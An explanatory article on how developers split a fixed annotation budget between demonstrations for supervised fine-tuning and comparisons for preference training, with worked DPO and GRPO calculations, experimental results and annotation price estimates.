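# Dividing human data between supervised fine-tuning and preference training

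## Demonstrations, comparisons and the two training stages

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually train a model in two further stages after it has learned to predict text. They first have it imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then adjust it using judgments about which of two answers is better (preference training). People have to produce both kinds of data, so developers must decide how much of each to pay for. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) ask how to divide a fixed annotation budget between the two, treating computing as cheap compared with annotation for models under 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

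### One prompt, two kinds of data

The starting point is a base model, a network trained on a very large amount of text to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. A base model writes fluently about almost anything, but it continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. If it is given "What is a security deposit for?", it may well produce four more questions, because web pages with one such question often contain a list of them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a mismatch of objectives, since predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

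A demonstration pairs a prompt with a response for the model to imitate. For the prompt "In two sentences, explain to a new tenant what a security deposit is for," an annotator might write: "A security deposit is money you give the landlord at the start of the lease to cover unpaid rent or damage. You get it back when you leave, minus the cost of repairs beyond normal wear."

A comparison consists of the same prompt, two responses (often sampled from a model), and a label for the better one. Suppose one response is the two sentences above and the other is an accurate five-paragraph account of tenancy law. The annotator marks the short one as chosen and the long one as rejected, without having to write a response.

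The demonstration specifies a whole answer, down to the wording, so it can introduce a format or skill that the base model would rarely produce unprompted. It contains no information about mistakes, so it doesn't mark the five paragraphs as wrong. The comparison isolates a difference between two answers, here whether they obey the length limit. But it doesn't show what an even better answer would look like, and if both samples are poor, the annotator can only pick the less poor one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Relative judgments are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time.

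Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) found in *Olmo 3* that answers no longer useful as demonstrations could still be useful as the chosen half of a comparison. Their reasoning model, part of a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, had already been through a large imitation stage. Further imitation of answers from a strong outside model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, made it worse. They then paired that model's answers with answers from a Qwen 3 model of 0.6 billion parameters and trained on the contrast. In the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, the score on a competition mathematics test (AIME 2025) rose from 66.2 to 70.7, though the score on a test of instruction following (IFEval) fell from 83.9 to 80.6. The larger model's answer was chosen by rule and no human judged the pairs, so the result is evidence about the form of the data but provides little evidence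 about human preference.

### The two losses

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the demonstrated responses. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces $y$ when given $x$. The quantity that training drives down, the loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

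where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the set of demonstrations, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and log is the natural logarithm. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a three-token answer has token probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the product is 0.09 and the loss is 2.41. Most of that (1.61) comes from the token at 0.2, so training pushes hardest where the model found the demonstration most surprising.

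*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness of imitation known from older work on robots and other agents that copy experts. During SFT the model only continues text that the demonstrator wrote, but in use it continues its own text. An early mistake can therefore lead to a context that no demonstration covers, where further errors accumulate.

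Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains on stored comparisons. It needs a second, frozen model to measure change from. This is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and it is usually the model that came out of SFT. For each response, DPO takes the log-ratio of its probabilities under the two models:

$$\rho_\theta(x,y) = \log\Big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\Big/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big)$$

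The loss then depends on the gap between the log-ratios of the two responses in a comparison:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ is the chosen response (the "winner") and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the "loser"). The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. Each log-ratio measures how much more or less probable a response has become since preference training began.

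Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that, partway through training, the log-ratio is +0.5 for the chosen response and −0.5 for the rejected one. The model is now about 1.65 times as likely as the reference to give the chosen response, and 0.61 times as likely to give the rejected one. The calculation runs:

- The gap between the log-ratios is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, so the term inside $\sigma$ is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.
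- $\sigma(0.1)$ is about 0.525.
- The loss is −log 0.525, or about 0.64.

Before preference training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, so training has lowered the loss on this pair only modestly. Lowering it to 0.1 would take a gap of about 22.5 between the log-ratios. Responses often run to hundreds of tokens, so even that gap needs only a small shift in log-probability at each token.

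Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update's weight shrinks once the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. In the example, the weight is $\sigma(-0.1)$, about 0.475, before scaling by $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −0.5 and −1.5 give the same loss as +0.5 and −0.5, even though in the first case the chosen response has become less probable. A demonstration loss rises when the responses it covers become less probable, which is one reason to think the two kinds of data are imperfect substitutes.

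The reference model also links the two stages. Money spent on demonstrations pays for the SFT model, which DPO then uses as the baseline for measuring changes in response probabilities. When no SFT model exists, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fitting a model to the chosen responses and using that as the reference, which amounts to running SFT on half of each comparison.

### Reward models, GRPO and verifiable rewards

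DPO simplifies an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses comparisons less directly. In RLHF, the developer first trains a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score $R(x,y)$. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2))$, and training fits the scores to the annotators' choices. The language model then writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective subtracts a penalty from the reward, $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. Without the penalty, the model can drift toward text that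 the reward model scores unreliably. Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from this objective by solving for the best model under a given reward and then rewriting the reward in terms of that model.

PPO normally needs another network, often as large as the language model, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not need this network. For each prompt, the model samples a group of answers (64 in that work). GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one answer out of four earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the good answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each bad one −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every weight is zero and the prompt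 contributes nothing. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups, and their variant also drops both the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation. GRPO's drawback is the extra sampling. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it often runs with far more answers per prompt than PPO, because an answer's weight depends entirely on how its reward compares with those of the other answers in its group.

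Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced it under that name as a final training stage for tasks such as mathematics, where the model earns a reward only if the check confirms its answer. In the usual form, given in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the reward is 1 for an answer equivalent to the correct one and 0 otherwise. Other checks run a program against tests or count the paragraphs in a reply. RLVR is often used with GRPO, but GRPO is an algorithm and RLVR is a source of reward, so either can be used without the other. DeepSeek's original GRPO experiments, for example, used a trained reward model.

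This distinction matters because much of the evidence on data budgets comes from RLVR, where a checker can score unlimited new answers at no annotation cost and without the disagreement found among human judges. Findings about how much SFT a model needs before RLVR may also apply to training on human comparisons, since both stages start from the same SFT model, but findings about how much second-stage data to buy apply much less well.

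The methods also differ in where the responses come from. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines on-policy training as using responses sampled from the current model, and off-policy training as using responses from elsewhere, such as annotators, other models or earlier versions of the same model. SFT on written demonstrations and DPO on stored pairs are off-policy, while PPO and GRPO are on-policy. Lambert and colleagues call their preference data on-policy because it includes answers from their own SFT model, but this description becomes less accurate with each DPO update.

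*DeepSeekMath* compares two versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. One trained on correct answers that the SFT model had produced beforehand, the other on correct answers generated by the current model during training. The two scored about the same early on, but the version trained on fresh answers later did clearly better on two mathematics benchmarks. This implies that comparison pairs built from today's SFT model become outdated if the developer later buys more demonstrations and retrains it.

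### InstructGPT and its successors

InstructGPT is the best-documented early example of the full sequence. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built this set of models from the base model GPT-3. They used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, whom they hired through Upwork and Scale AI, and assembled three training sets.

OpenAI used 12,725 prompts for SFT, of which contractors wrote 11,295 and customers of its test interface submitted 1,430. Contractors also wrote the demonstrations, which were short, with a median of 18 tokens on contractor prompts. The prompt count overstates the variety, because the team made several entries from one instruction by swapping the worked examples inside it. The reward model dataset had 33,207 prompts, 6,623 from contractors and 26,584 from customers, and contractors ranked four to nine model outputs for each. Reinforcement learning used 31,144 customer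 prompts and no human labels, since the reward model supplied the scores.

The share of human data that went to demonstrations depends on the unit counted. Demonstrations accounted for about 28 per cent of the prompts. If each ranking is instead counted as the pairs of outputs it compares, their share falls to between 1 and 6 per cent, because a ranking of four outputs yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36.

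Both stages helped. Contractors preferred the SFT model's outputs to GPT-3's, even when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt, and preferred the final model's outputs to the SFT model's. At the largest size, they chose InstructGPT over plain GPT-3 in 85 per cent of direct comparisons. However, reinforcement learning somewhat reduced performance on standard language benchmarks, an instance of forgetting. The main experiments used only this division of human data between the stages, so they don't show whether it was a good one.

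Pipelines from 2025 and 2026 keep the same sequence but use models for more of the work. Jiang and colleagues report a move towards combining SFT with reinforcement learning, and towards data generated by openly available models. For Olmo 3's reasoning models, the outside models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote most of the new demonstrations. DPO is followed by an RLVR stage with roughly 100,000 prompts, in which a language model judges open-ended chat. Models also produced most of the comparisons for Olmo 3 Instruct, the non-reasoning version. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), these comprise 125,000 pairs that match a strong model's answer with a weak model's, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) gives the overall sizes of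 Olmo 3 Instruct's data.

| Pipeline | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Demonstrations as share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | 12,725 | 33,207 ranked prompts | 28% |
| Tülu 3 (Lambert and colleagues) | 939,344 | 354,192 | 73% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B (Ettinger and colleagues) | 2,268,468 | 200,000 | 92% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*) | 2,152,112 | 259,922 | 89% |

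The last column doesn't show that demonstrations deserve nine tenths of the budget, particularly for a team that pays people for every answer. When a model writes the answers, the number of examples is no longer a guide to their cost. Olmo 3's demonstrations also repeat some prompts up to 16 times with different answers. Ettinger and colleagues tuned the number of comparisons as a training setting because they found that preference training worked best when it stopped early.

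### The allocation problem

Raghavendra and colleagues state that problem in its simplest form. A developer has a base model, a task and an annotation budget $B$. The developer chooses an SFT share $r$ from 0 to 1, then spends $rB$ on demonstrations and $(1-r)B$ on data for preference training. The model is trained on the demonstrations first and the preference data second, and its final score is $S(r, B)$. The aim is to find the $r$ that maximizes $S$ for a given $B$. At $r = 1$ there is no preference stage, and at $r = 0$ preference training starts directly from the base model.

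If $B$ counts examples, a budget of 10,000 with $r = 0.25$ means 2,500 demonstrations and 7,500 comparisons. If $B$ is money and $r$ is the share spent on demonstrations, the budget buys $rB/c_d$ demonstrations and $(1-r)B/c_p$ comparisons, where $c_d$ is the price of one demonstration and $c_p$ is the price of one comparison. The two definitions give the same ratio of demonstrations to comparisons only when the prices are equal.

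The formulation assumes that prompts are already available, so the budget covers only responses and judgments. It also assumes that the task starts with no labelled data and that engineering costs are the same for both stages. These simplifications are fair for a small model and a single task. They fit RLVR badly, because its second stage requires checkable prompts and computing time but hardly any annotation.

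Choosing $r$ still leaves a good deal open. A developer has to settle at least five things:

- How to split the budget, which is the choice of $r$ itself, and whether the best value changes as $B$ grows.
- Which examples go to which stage. An answer the model can no longer learn from by imitation may still be worth having in a comparison, as happened with Olmo 3.
- Whether a prompt may serve in both stages. Raghavendra and colleagues kept the prompts separate after early trials with reuse went badly, whereas Lambert and colleagues used many of the same prompts for SFT and DPO.
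- Which stage runs first. SFT usually does, partly because DPO needs a reference model.
- Whether to keep two stages at all. Both losses depend on log-probabilities from the same network, so a developer can add them together and train on demonstrations and comparisons in a single run. There is then no finished SFT model to act as the reference, and the developer has to find another one or use a loss that needs none.

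## How the split affects performance at a fixed number of examples

Raghavendra and colleagues did more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs to see how the score $S$ changes with the SFT share $r$. They tested four tasks separately, with budgets of between 100 and 20,000 examples and SFT shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. They counted a demonstration and a comparison as one example each, which assumes that both cost the same. They relaxed this assumption only in separate cost simulations.

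The main models were the base versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). The team also ran smaller models from the same families, down to 1 billion parameters. Each run consisted of two passes (epochs) over its demonstrations, then two over its comparisons using DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. To make so many runs practical, the team used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original network and trains small matrices added to its layers.

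People supplied the annotations for two of the tasks, and language models supplied them for the other two.

| Task | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Annotations | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Reddit posts with summaries | Pairs of summaries of Reddit posts | Human | Win rate against a reference summary |
| Helpfulness | Top-rated answers from HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 | Top-rated against bottom-rated answers from the same datasets | Human | Win rate against a reference answer |
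| Instruction following | Tülu 3 persona data | Tülu 3 persona data | Synthetic | IFEval accuracy |
| Grade school mathematics | GPT-4o solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems | Sampled solutions scored by GPT-4o | Synthetic | GSM8K accuracy |

Raghavendra and colleagues never mixed human and synthetic annotations within a task, because a difference in their quality could be mistaken for a difference between the training stages. Their evidence on human data therefore comes only from summarization and helpfulness, and human input is limited even in those tasks. The helpfulness comparisons come from ratings of individual answers rather than direct choices between two, and GPT-4o picked the winning summaries and answers at test time.

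### Small budgets and large ones

With fewer than about 1,000 examples, SFT alone beat every mixture. As the number of examples grew, mixtures did better than SFT alone, and the best mixtures were increasingly those made up mostly of comparisons. Raghavendra and colleagues suggest about three comparisons for each demonstration. They saw a similar pattern when they replaced DPO with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a related method that learns from single answers labelled good or bad.

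I would be wrong to treat 1,000 as a sharp threshold.

In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on largely the same data with models of up to 14 billion parameters. Below 5,000 examples, their curves were noisy, particularly for small models, and the ranking of the splits changed from one budget to the next. They left those budgets out of their main analysis.

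Small budgets also mean very little training. Raghavendra and colleagues updated the model once for every 16 examples, so a budget of 400 with a 25 per cent SFT share gives about 13 updates on demonstrations and 38 on comparisons. The DPO updates also used a tenth of the SFT learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Some of SFT's advantage at small budgets may therefore come from DPO runs that ended before the model had changed much, and more passes over the same comparisons might move the threshold.

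The best-known result concerns larger budgets. On summarization, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples at a 25 per cent SFT share did about as well as 20,000 at 75 per cent. It is worth working out what each budget buys:

- 5,000 examples at 25 per cent are 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons.
- 20,000 examples at 75 per cent are 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons.

The larger budget includes more demonstrations and more comparisons but produces no better score. Either the extra 13,750 demonstrations added almost nothing, or they did some harm that the extra comparisons made up for. The first seems more likely, since earlier work by Raghavendra found that gains from SFT follow a power law, with each further improvement needing much more data than the last. An additional problem in mathematics is that GSM8K has only about 7,500 training examples, by Wang and colleagues'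 count, so 15,000 demonstrations would mean roughly two solutions to each problem.

This is good evidence against buying as many as 15,000 demonstrations for a single narrow task. It is weaker evidence about how many comparisons to buy, because the two budgets differ by only 1,250 comparisons.

In mathematics, even the best split improved only modestly on SFT alone, perhaps partly because of how the comparisons were scored. GPT-4o scored each solution from 1 to 5 and gave a correct solution 4 instead of 5 for a small formatting fault, such as ending with "Thus, the answer is 16" instead of the bare number after the required marker. Training on a pair scored 5 and 4 teaches the model formatting, which it has already learned from the demonstrations, and does not improve its arithmetic.

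Wang and colleagues found that the performance gap between splits narrowed above 5,000 examples, so they study a near-optimal region instead of a single best share. This is consistent with a growing preference for comparisons, since one split can stay ahead while its lead shrinks. A developer with 15,000 examples therefore has less to lose from a poor split than the three-to-one recommendation might suggest, as long as some of the budget goes to SFT.

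### The cold start

The only clearly bad split was to use no examples for SFT, which leads to the cold start problem. When Raghavendra and colleagues applied DPO directly to base models, the smaller ones improved little or not at all on any task. With enough comparisons, larger ones got better at summarization and instruction following, but they improved only modestly in mathematics. SFT steadily improved the same base models at every size.

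To find out how much SFT is needed, Raghavendra and colleagues fixed the budget at 10,000 examples and trained Llama 3.1 8B with SFT shares of 10 per cent (1,000 demonstrations), 1 per cent (100) and zero. They tested mathematics and instruction following, using both DPO and KTO. Instruction following improved gradually with more SFT, but a small amount greatly improved mathematics. They report gains of 15 to 20 per cent on benchmarks such as GSM8K with an SFT share below 10 per cent.

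The researchers then read 50 randomly chosen GSM8K answers from each model and checked whether the final answer was right, whether the response contained any multistep reasoning, and whether it followed the exact format. The prompt asked for numbered steps, but the base model often replied with a word or a phrase. The model trained on 10,000 comparisons attempted to reason more often, but it didn't use the required format and wasn't meaningfully more accurate. The model trained on 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons used the right format and scored much better.

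The lengths of the answers fit this account:

| Llama 3 8B, trained on | Average length in characters |
|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 289 |
| 1,000 demonstrations | 426 |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 comparisons | 446 |
| 10,000 comparisons | 568 |
| *Training data, for reference* | *457* |

Training only on comparisons made the model's answers longer than those in the training data, and much of the extra length was rambling. One test problem asks for the price of boots that cost \$5 more than two pairs of heels together, one pair at \$33 and the other at twice that. The answer is \$104. The base model answered \$200. After training on 1,000 demonstrations, the model set out its steps properly and reached \$99 for the heels, but then subtracted the \$5 instead of adding it. The model trained only on comparisons wrote some confused algebra, then repeated one line until its output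 ended, without giving an answer. The model trained on both kinds of data answered \$104. A single problem can't show how the models perform on average, but this one illustrates what each kind of data contributes.

Why can't 10,000 comparisons teach a format that 1,000 demonstrations can? Raghavendra and colleagues point to the reference model. The RLHF objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO has a known best solution:

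$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. If the reference model hardly ever gives an answer, that factor multiplies a probability close to zero.

Suppose the base model writes a solution in the required format once in a million attempts, and that such a solution earns a reward 1 higher than a bare answer. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so even the ideal model would use the format only about 2 per cent of the time. If a few demonstrations first raised the format to half of all attempts, the same factor would make it almost certain, even though only the reference model had changed.

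Lowering $\beta$ weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the example, halving it to 0.05 squares the factor, to about 485 million, which is enough to make the format the likely output even if it starts with a probability of one in a million. Raghavendra and colleagues tried lower values on the base model with 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons. Mathematics scores rose only slightly, so the penalty is probably only part of the problem.

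Another possible cause is how the team built the mathematics comparisons. They sampled the solutions from a Llama 3.1 8B model already fine-tuned on 1,000 demonstrations, so most of the chosen and rejected solutions were probably written in steps, unlike the bare answers typical of the base model. If so, few comparisons had a bare answer as the rejected solution. DPO can make the chosen solution more likely relative to the rejected one without making either more likely than a bare answer such as "\$200".

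The budget doesn't count 1,000 demonstrations that the run with no SFT still depended on. Those demonstrations were used to train the model that generated the run's comparisons.

### A protein task with rewards in place of comparisons

SFT also proved necessary in an experiment that used no comparisons. Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, divided 20,000 examples between SFT and GRPO. The model received a numerical representation of a protein and some text about it, and predicted the protein's functions using terms from a standard vocabulary, the Gene Ontology. The SFT demonstrations were synthetic reasoning traces. The GRPO reward was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong functions and missing ones. The out-of-domain test used two species excluded from training.

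| SFT / GRPO share | F1, in-domain | F1, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 100 | 0.771 | 0.795 |
| 20 / 80 | 0.947 | 0.969 |
| 25 / 75 | 0.943 | 0.962 |
| 40 / 60 | 0.917 | 0.936 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.929 | 0.957 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.906 | 0.910 |
| 80 / 20 | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| 100 / 0 | 0.277 | 0.318 |

The best split is close to the one Raghavendra and colleagues recommend, but the similarity is weaker evidence than it seems. The protein experiments used only one random seed, and the score rises between the 40 and 50 per cent shares, against the general trend, so a difference as small as the one between 20 and 25 per cent is not meaningful.

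The scores at both ends of the table are also hard to interpret. Fesser and colleagues report training all 4 billion of the model's weights in the run without SFT, but only LoRA matrices in the other runs, so the low score at 0 per cent may partly reflect the different training method. At the other end, SFT alone scores 0.277, and moving 4,000 examples from SFT to GRPO more than triples that score. The GRPO reward was the same F1 score that the team used for the test. They also noticed that the 4-billion-parameter model tended to keep reasoning without giving a final answer when it always picked the most probable token. Some of the increase may therefore come from the model learning to finish its answers and to list functions in a way that scores well, without gaining any new knowledge of proteins.

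The table also doesn't establish that more GRPO data is better. In a separate experiment with a stronger KL penalty and one pass of GRPO, in-domain F1 was 0.935 with 4,000 examples and 0.877 with 20,000.

For human preference data, this study supports doing some SFT first, but the share it gives to SFT carries over poorly. Both stages used the same kind of record, a protein whose functions biologists had already established, so the team was choosing how to use its labels, while a developer choosing between demonstrations and comparisons is deciding which labels to buy.

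### Expert demonstrations judged by experts

Human assessors did the judging in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), a study of Islamic ethics, theology and law. Seven experts spent about a year collecting questions that language models answered badly by the standards of those traditions. They wrote, edited or approved better answers. The team added the resulting 2,782 demonstrations and 5,386 comparisons to a general training mixture for a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3.

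They trained a baseline without the expert data, one model with the expert demonstrations, and one with both the demonstrations and the comparisons. Three senior experts then compared the models' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written each one.

| Models compared | First preferred | Second preferred | Tie | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline and demonstrations | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
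| Baseline and both kinds | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| Demonstrations and both kinds | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The demonstrations made a large difference. The comparisons added a small one that was not statistically significant (p = 0.166). This appears to conflict with the findings of Raghavendra and colleagues, which imply that comparisons should help when there are about 8,200 examples and a third of them are demonstrations.

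I don't think the conflict is real.

 

The number of examples wasn't fixed. No run used the extra 5,386 examples for more demonstrations, and none used the expert comparisons alone. All three models also went through DPO on roughly 190,000 general comparisons. The last row therefore measures the value of adding the expert comparisons to an existing preference stage.

The comparisons also contained little new information. Sencar and colleagues assembled them from answers that the experts had marked as unacceptable while looking for questions. Every prompt came from the demonstration set, and in 91 per cent of the pairs an expert had written the chosen answer, so SFT had usually covered it already. DPO mainly added the rejected answers. But the pairs needed no separate round of annotation, so even a small gain may make them worth using.

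The measurement was also weak, because the assessors often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.142 overall and 0.036 for the comparison between the two expert-trained models. With agreement that low, a test of 150 questions could easily miss a real difference. The assessors had also led the teams that wrote the data, and they tended to prefer longer answers. The model with expert demonstrations averaged 340 words against the baseline's 152, and this difference in length may have inflated its win. Length can't explain the result in the last row, where the averages were 340 and 335.

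### How far the results carry

Raghavendra and colleagues trained on one task at a time and mostly tested on similar material. The mathematics and summarization tests came from the same datasets as the demonstrations, though the helpfulness test used prompts from a different one. This matters because the best split can depend on the test. In another experiment, Fesser and colleagues had models pick the most promising drug target from five genes, and divided eight epochs between SFT and GRPO. On familiar diseases, their 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.847 with two epochs of SFT and 0.861 with eight, which is hardly a difference. On a disease absent from training, the same two settings scored 0.757 and 0.568. A developer who tested only on familiar diseases would have had no warning. (The experiment divided passes over the data and not examples, and an epoch of GRPO takes more computing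 than an epoch of SFT.)

Single-task experiments probably also underestimate how much SFT data a general assistant needs. A thousand demonstrations were enough to teach one way of laying out school arithmetic, but a general assistant has to handle many kinds of request, and these experiments don't show that putting 10 per cent of its budget into SFT would cover them all. Wang and colleagues also trained on single tasks, and they list broader training mixtures as an open question. Their work is not fully independent either, since they reused the mathematics data that Raghavendra and colleagues had made.

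Using LoRA may have biased the results in favor of comparisons. The capacity of LoRA's added matrices depends on their rank, which Raghavendra and colleagues set at 32 for both stages. When Fesser and colleagues varied the rank on the drug-target task, SFT improved as the rank rose from 16 to 64 or 256, while GRPO gained little beyond 16. If the same holds for DPO, a rank of 32 limits SFT more than it limits DPO, and large sets of demonstrations would perform better than they do here if all the weights were trained.

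Raghavendra and colleagues found that DPO without SFT worked better on the larger models they tested, at least for summarization and instruction following, so the cold start may be milder in models much bigger than 8 billion parameters. They also point out that recent reasoning models have improved at analytical tasks through reinforcement learning without any SFT.

Finally, DPO and KTO learn from stored answers. The team chose such methods so that every run would use exactly the same data. This makes the runs easier to compare but leaves out reward models like InstructGPT's, which can keep scoring new answers. Wang and colleagues tested GRPO and saw broadly similar patterns with more noise, but their rewards came from the tasks' own evaluation metrics. None of these experiments used its comparisons to train a reward model, so they don't show how much a comparison helps when used that way.

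## Choosing a split when the two kinds of data cost different amounts

Raghavendra and colleagues suggest about three comparisons for each demonstration, on the assumption that both cost the same. When the prices differ, a share of the money is no longer the same as a share of the examples. Let $\rho = c_d/c_p$ be the price of a demonstration divided by the price of a comparison. If a developer spends a share $r$ of the money on demonstrations, their share of the examples is

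$$q = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)\rho}$$

If a demonstration costs ten times as much as a comparison, spending half the money on demonstrations makes them only 9 per cent of the examples. A developer therefore needs a value for this cost ratio, $\rho$, before applying any advice about splits, and the evidence for the published values is weak.

### Where the prices come from

For synthetic data, Raghavendra and colleagues paid \$0.0023 per school mathematics demonstration from GPT-4o and \$0.0011 per comparison in early 2025, a ratio of about 2:1. For human data, they used prices from other papers, \$0.50 to \$1.00 per demonstration and \$0.67 per comparison, and put the ratio between 2:1 and 1:1. Those prices actually give a ratio between 1.5:1 and 0.75:1, so a comparison could cost more than a demonstration.

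Neither human price fits its purpose well. The demonstration price comes from *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which describes a platform where annotators write examples that a model will misclassify but another person will not. That is a different task from writing a good answer to a user's question. The comparison price of \$0.67 comes from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a study of AI labels as a substitute for human ones. It is an estimate based on 304 words at Google Cloud's list price of about \$0.11 per 50 words for classification work, and it leaves out the cost of training annotators and the higher rates that experts charge.

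Newer figures for comparisons vary by more than a factor of ten. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward model project with fewer than 20 trained annotators, reports \$0.10 to \$0.70 per pair, with each judgment taking between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates \$1.30 to \$1.55 by dividing the \$60,000 or more that an earlier project paid its crowdworkers by the 39,000 to 45,000 samples it collected. That project was about provoking harmful answers from models, so this price also comes from a different task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts one human preference at \$1 or more, and sometimes above \$10 per prompt. The same book describes a contract of about \$500,000 as a smaller one and warns that buyers often have to throw out much of the first few batches, which raises the price of each usable comparison.

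Recent prices for written demonstrations are harder to find. *OpenCUA* (2025) reports paying about \$20,000 for 22,000 demonstrations of people doing computer tasks, or roughly \$0.90 each, plus \$0.60 per task for reasoning written by a model. The \$0.90 price falls inside the \$0.50 to \$1.00 range, but the annotators were operating software at about ten tasks an hour and did not have to write answers.

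Experts cost far more, and advertisements usually give their pay by the hour. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which AITraining.jobs compiles from annotation platforms' advertisements, showed a median of \$90 an hour on 4 December 2026 for mathematics and science work open to US residents. The platforms' medians for law, medicine and finance ranged from \$24 to \$300 an hour. These are the rates offered to workers, and a developer who hires through a platform presumably pays more.

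凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report, illustrates the work behind expert demonstrations through a writer who saw an advertisement for copywriting at \$45 an hour or more and later joined a project run by the data company Mercor. Several hundred people on the project wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria for what made them ideal, and each task took several hours. At \$45 an hour, a three-hour task would cost \$135 in wages, more than a hundred times the price that Raghavendra and colleagues used.

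If the same experts write the demonstrations and judge the comparisons, their hourly rate cancels out of $\rho$. For example, the ratio is 6:1 at any wage if an expert needs an hour to write an answer and ten minutes to judge a pair. The wage still determines how many examples the budget can buy, which may matter more than the ratio. At \$135 a task, \$10,000 buys 74 demonstrations and no comparisons, which is well within the range where SFT alone beat every mixture.

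According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, synthetic data has largely replaced human-written demonstrations, while leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. At \$0.0023 per synthetic demonstration and \$0.67 per human comparison, a comparison costs about 290 times as much as a demonstration. The demonstrations are then practically free, so the developer can decide how many to use based on what helps the model.

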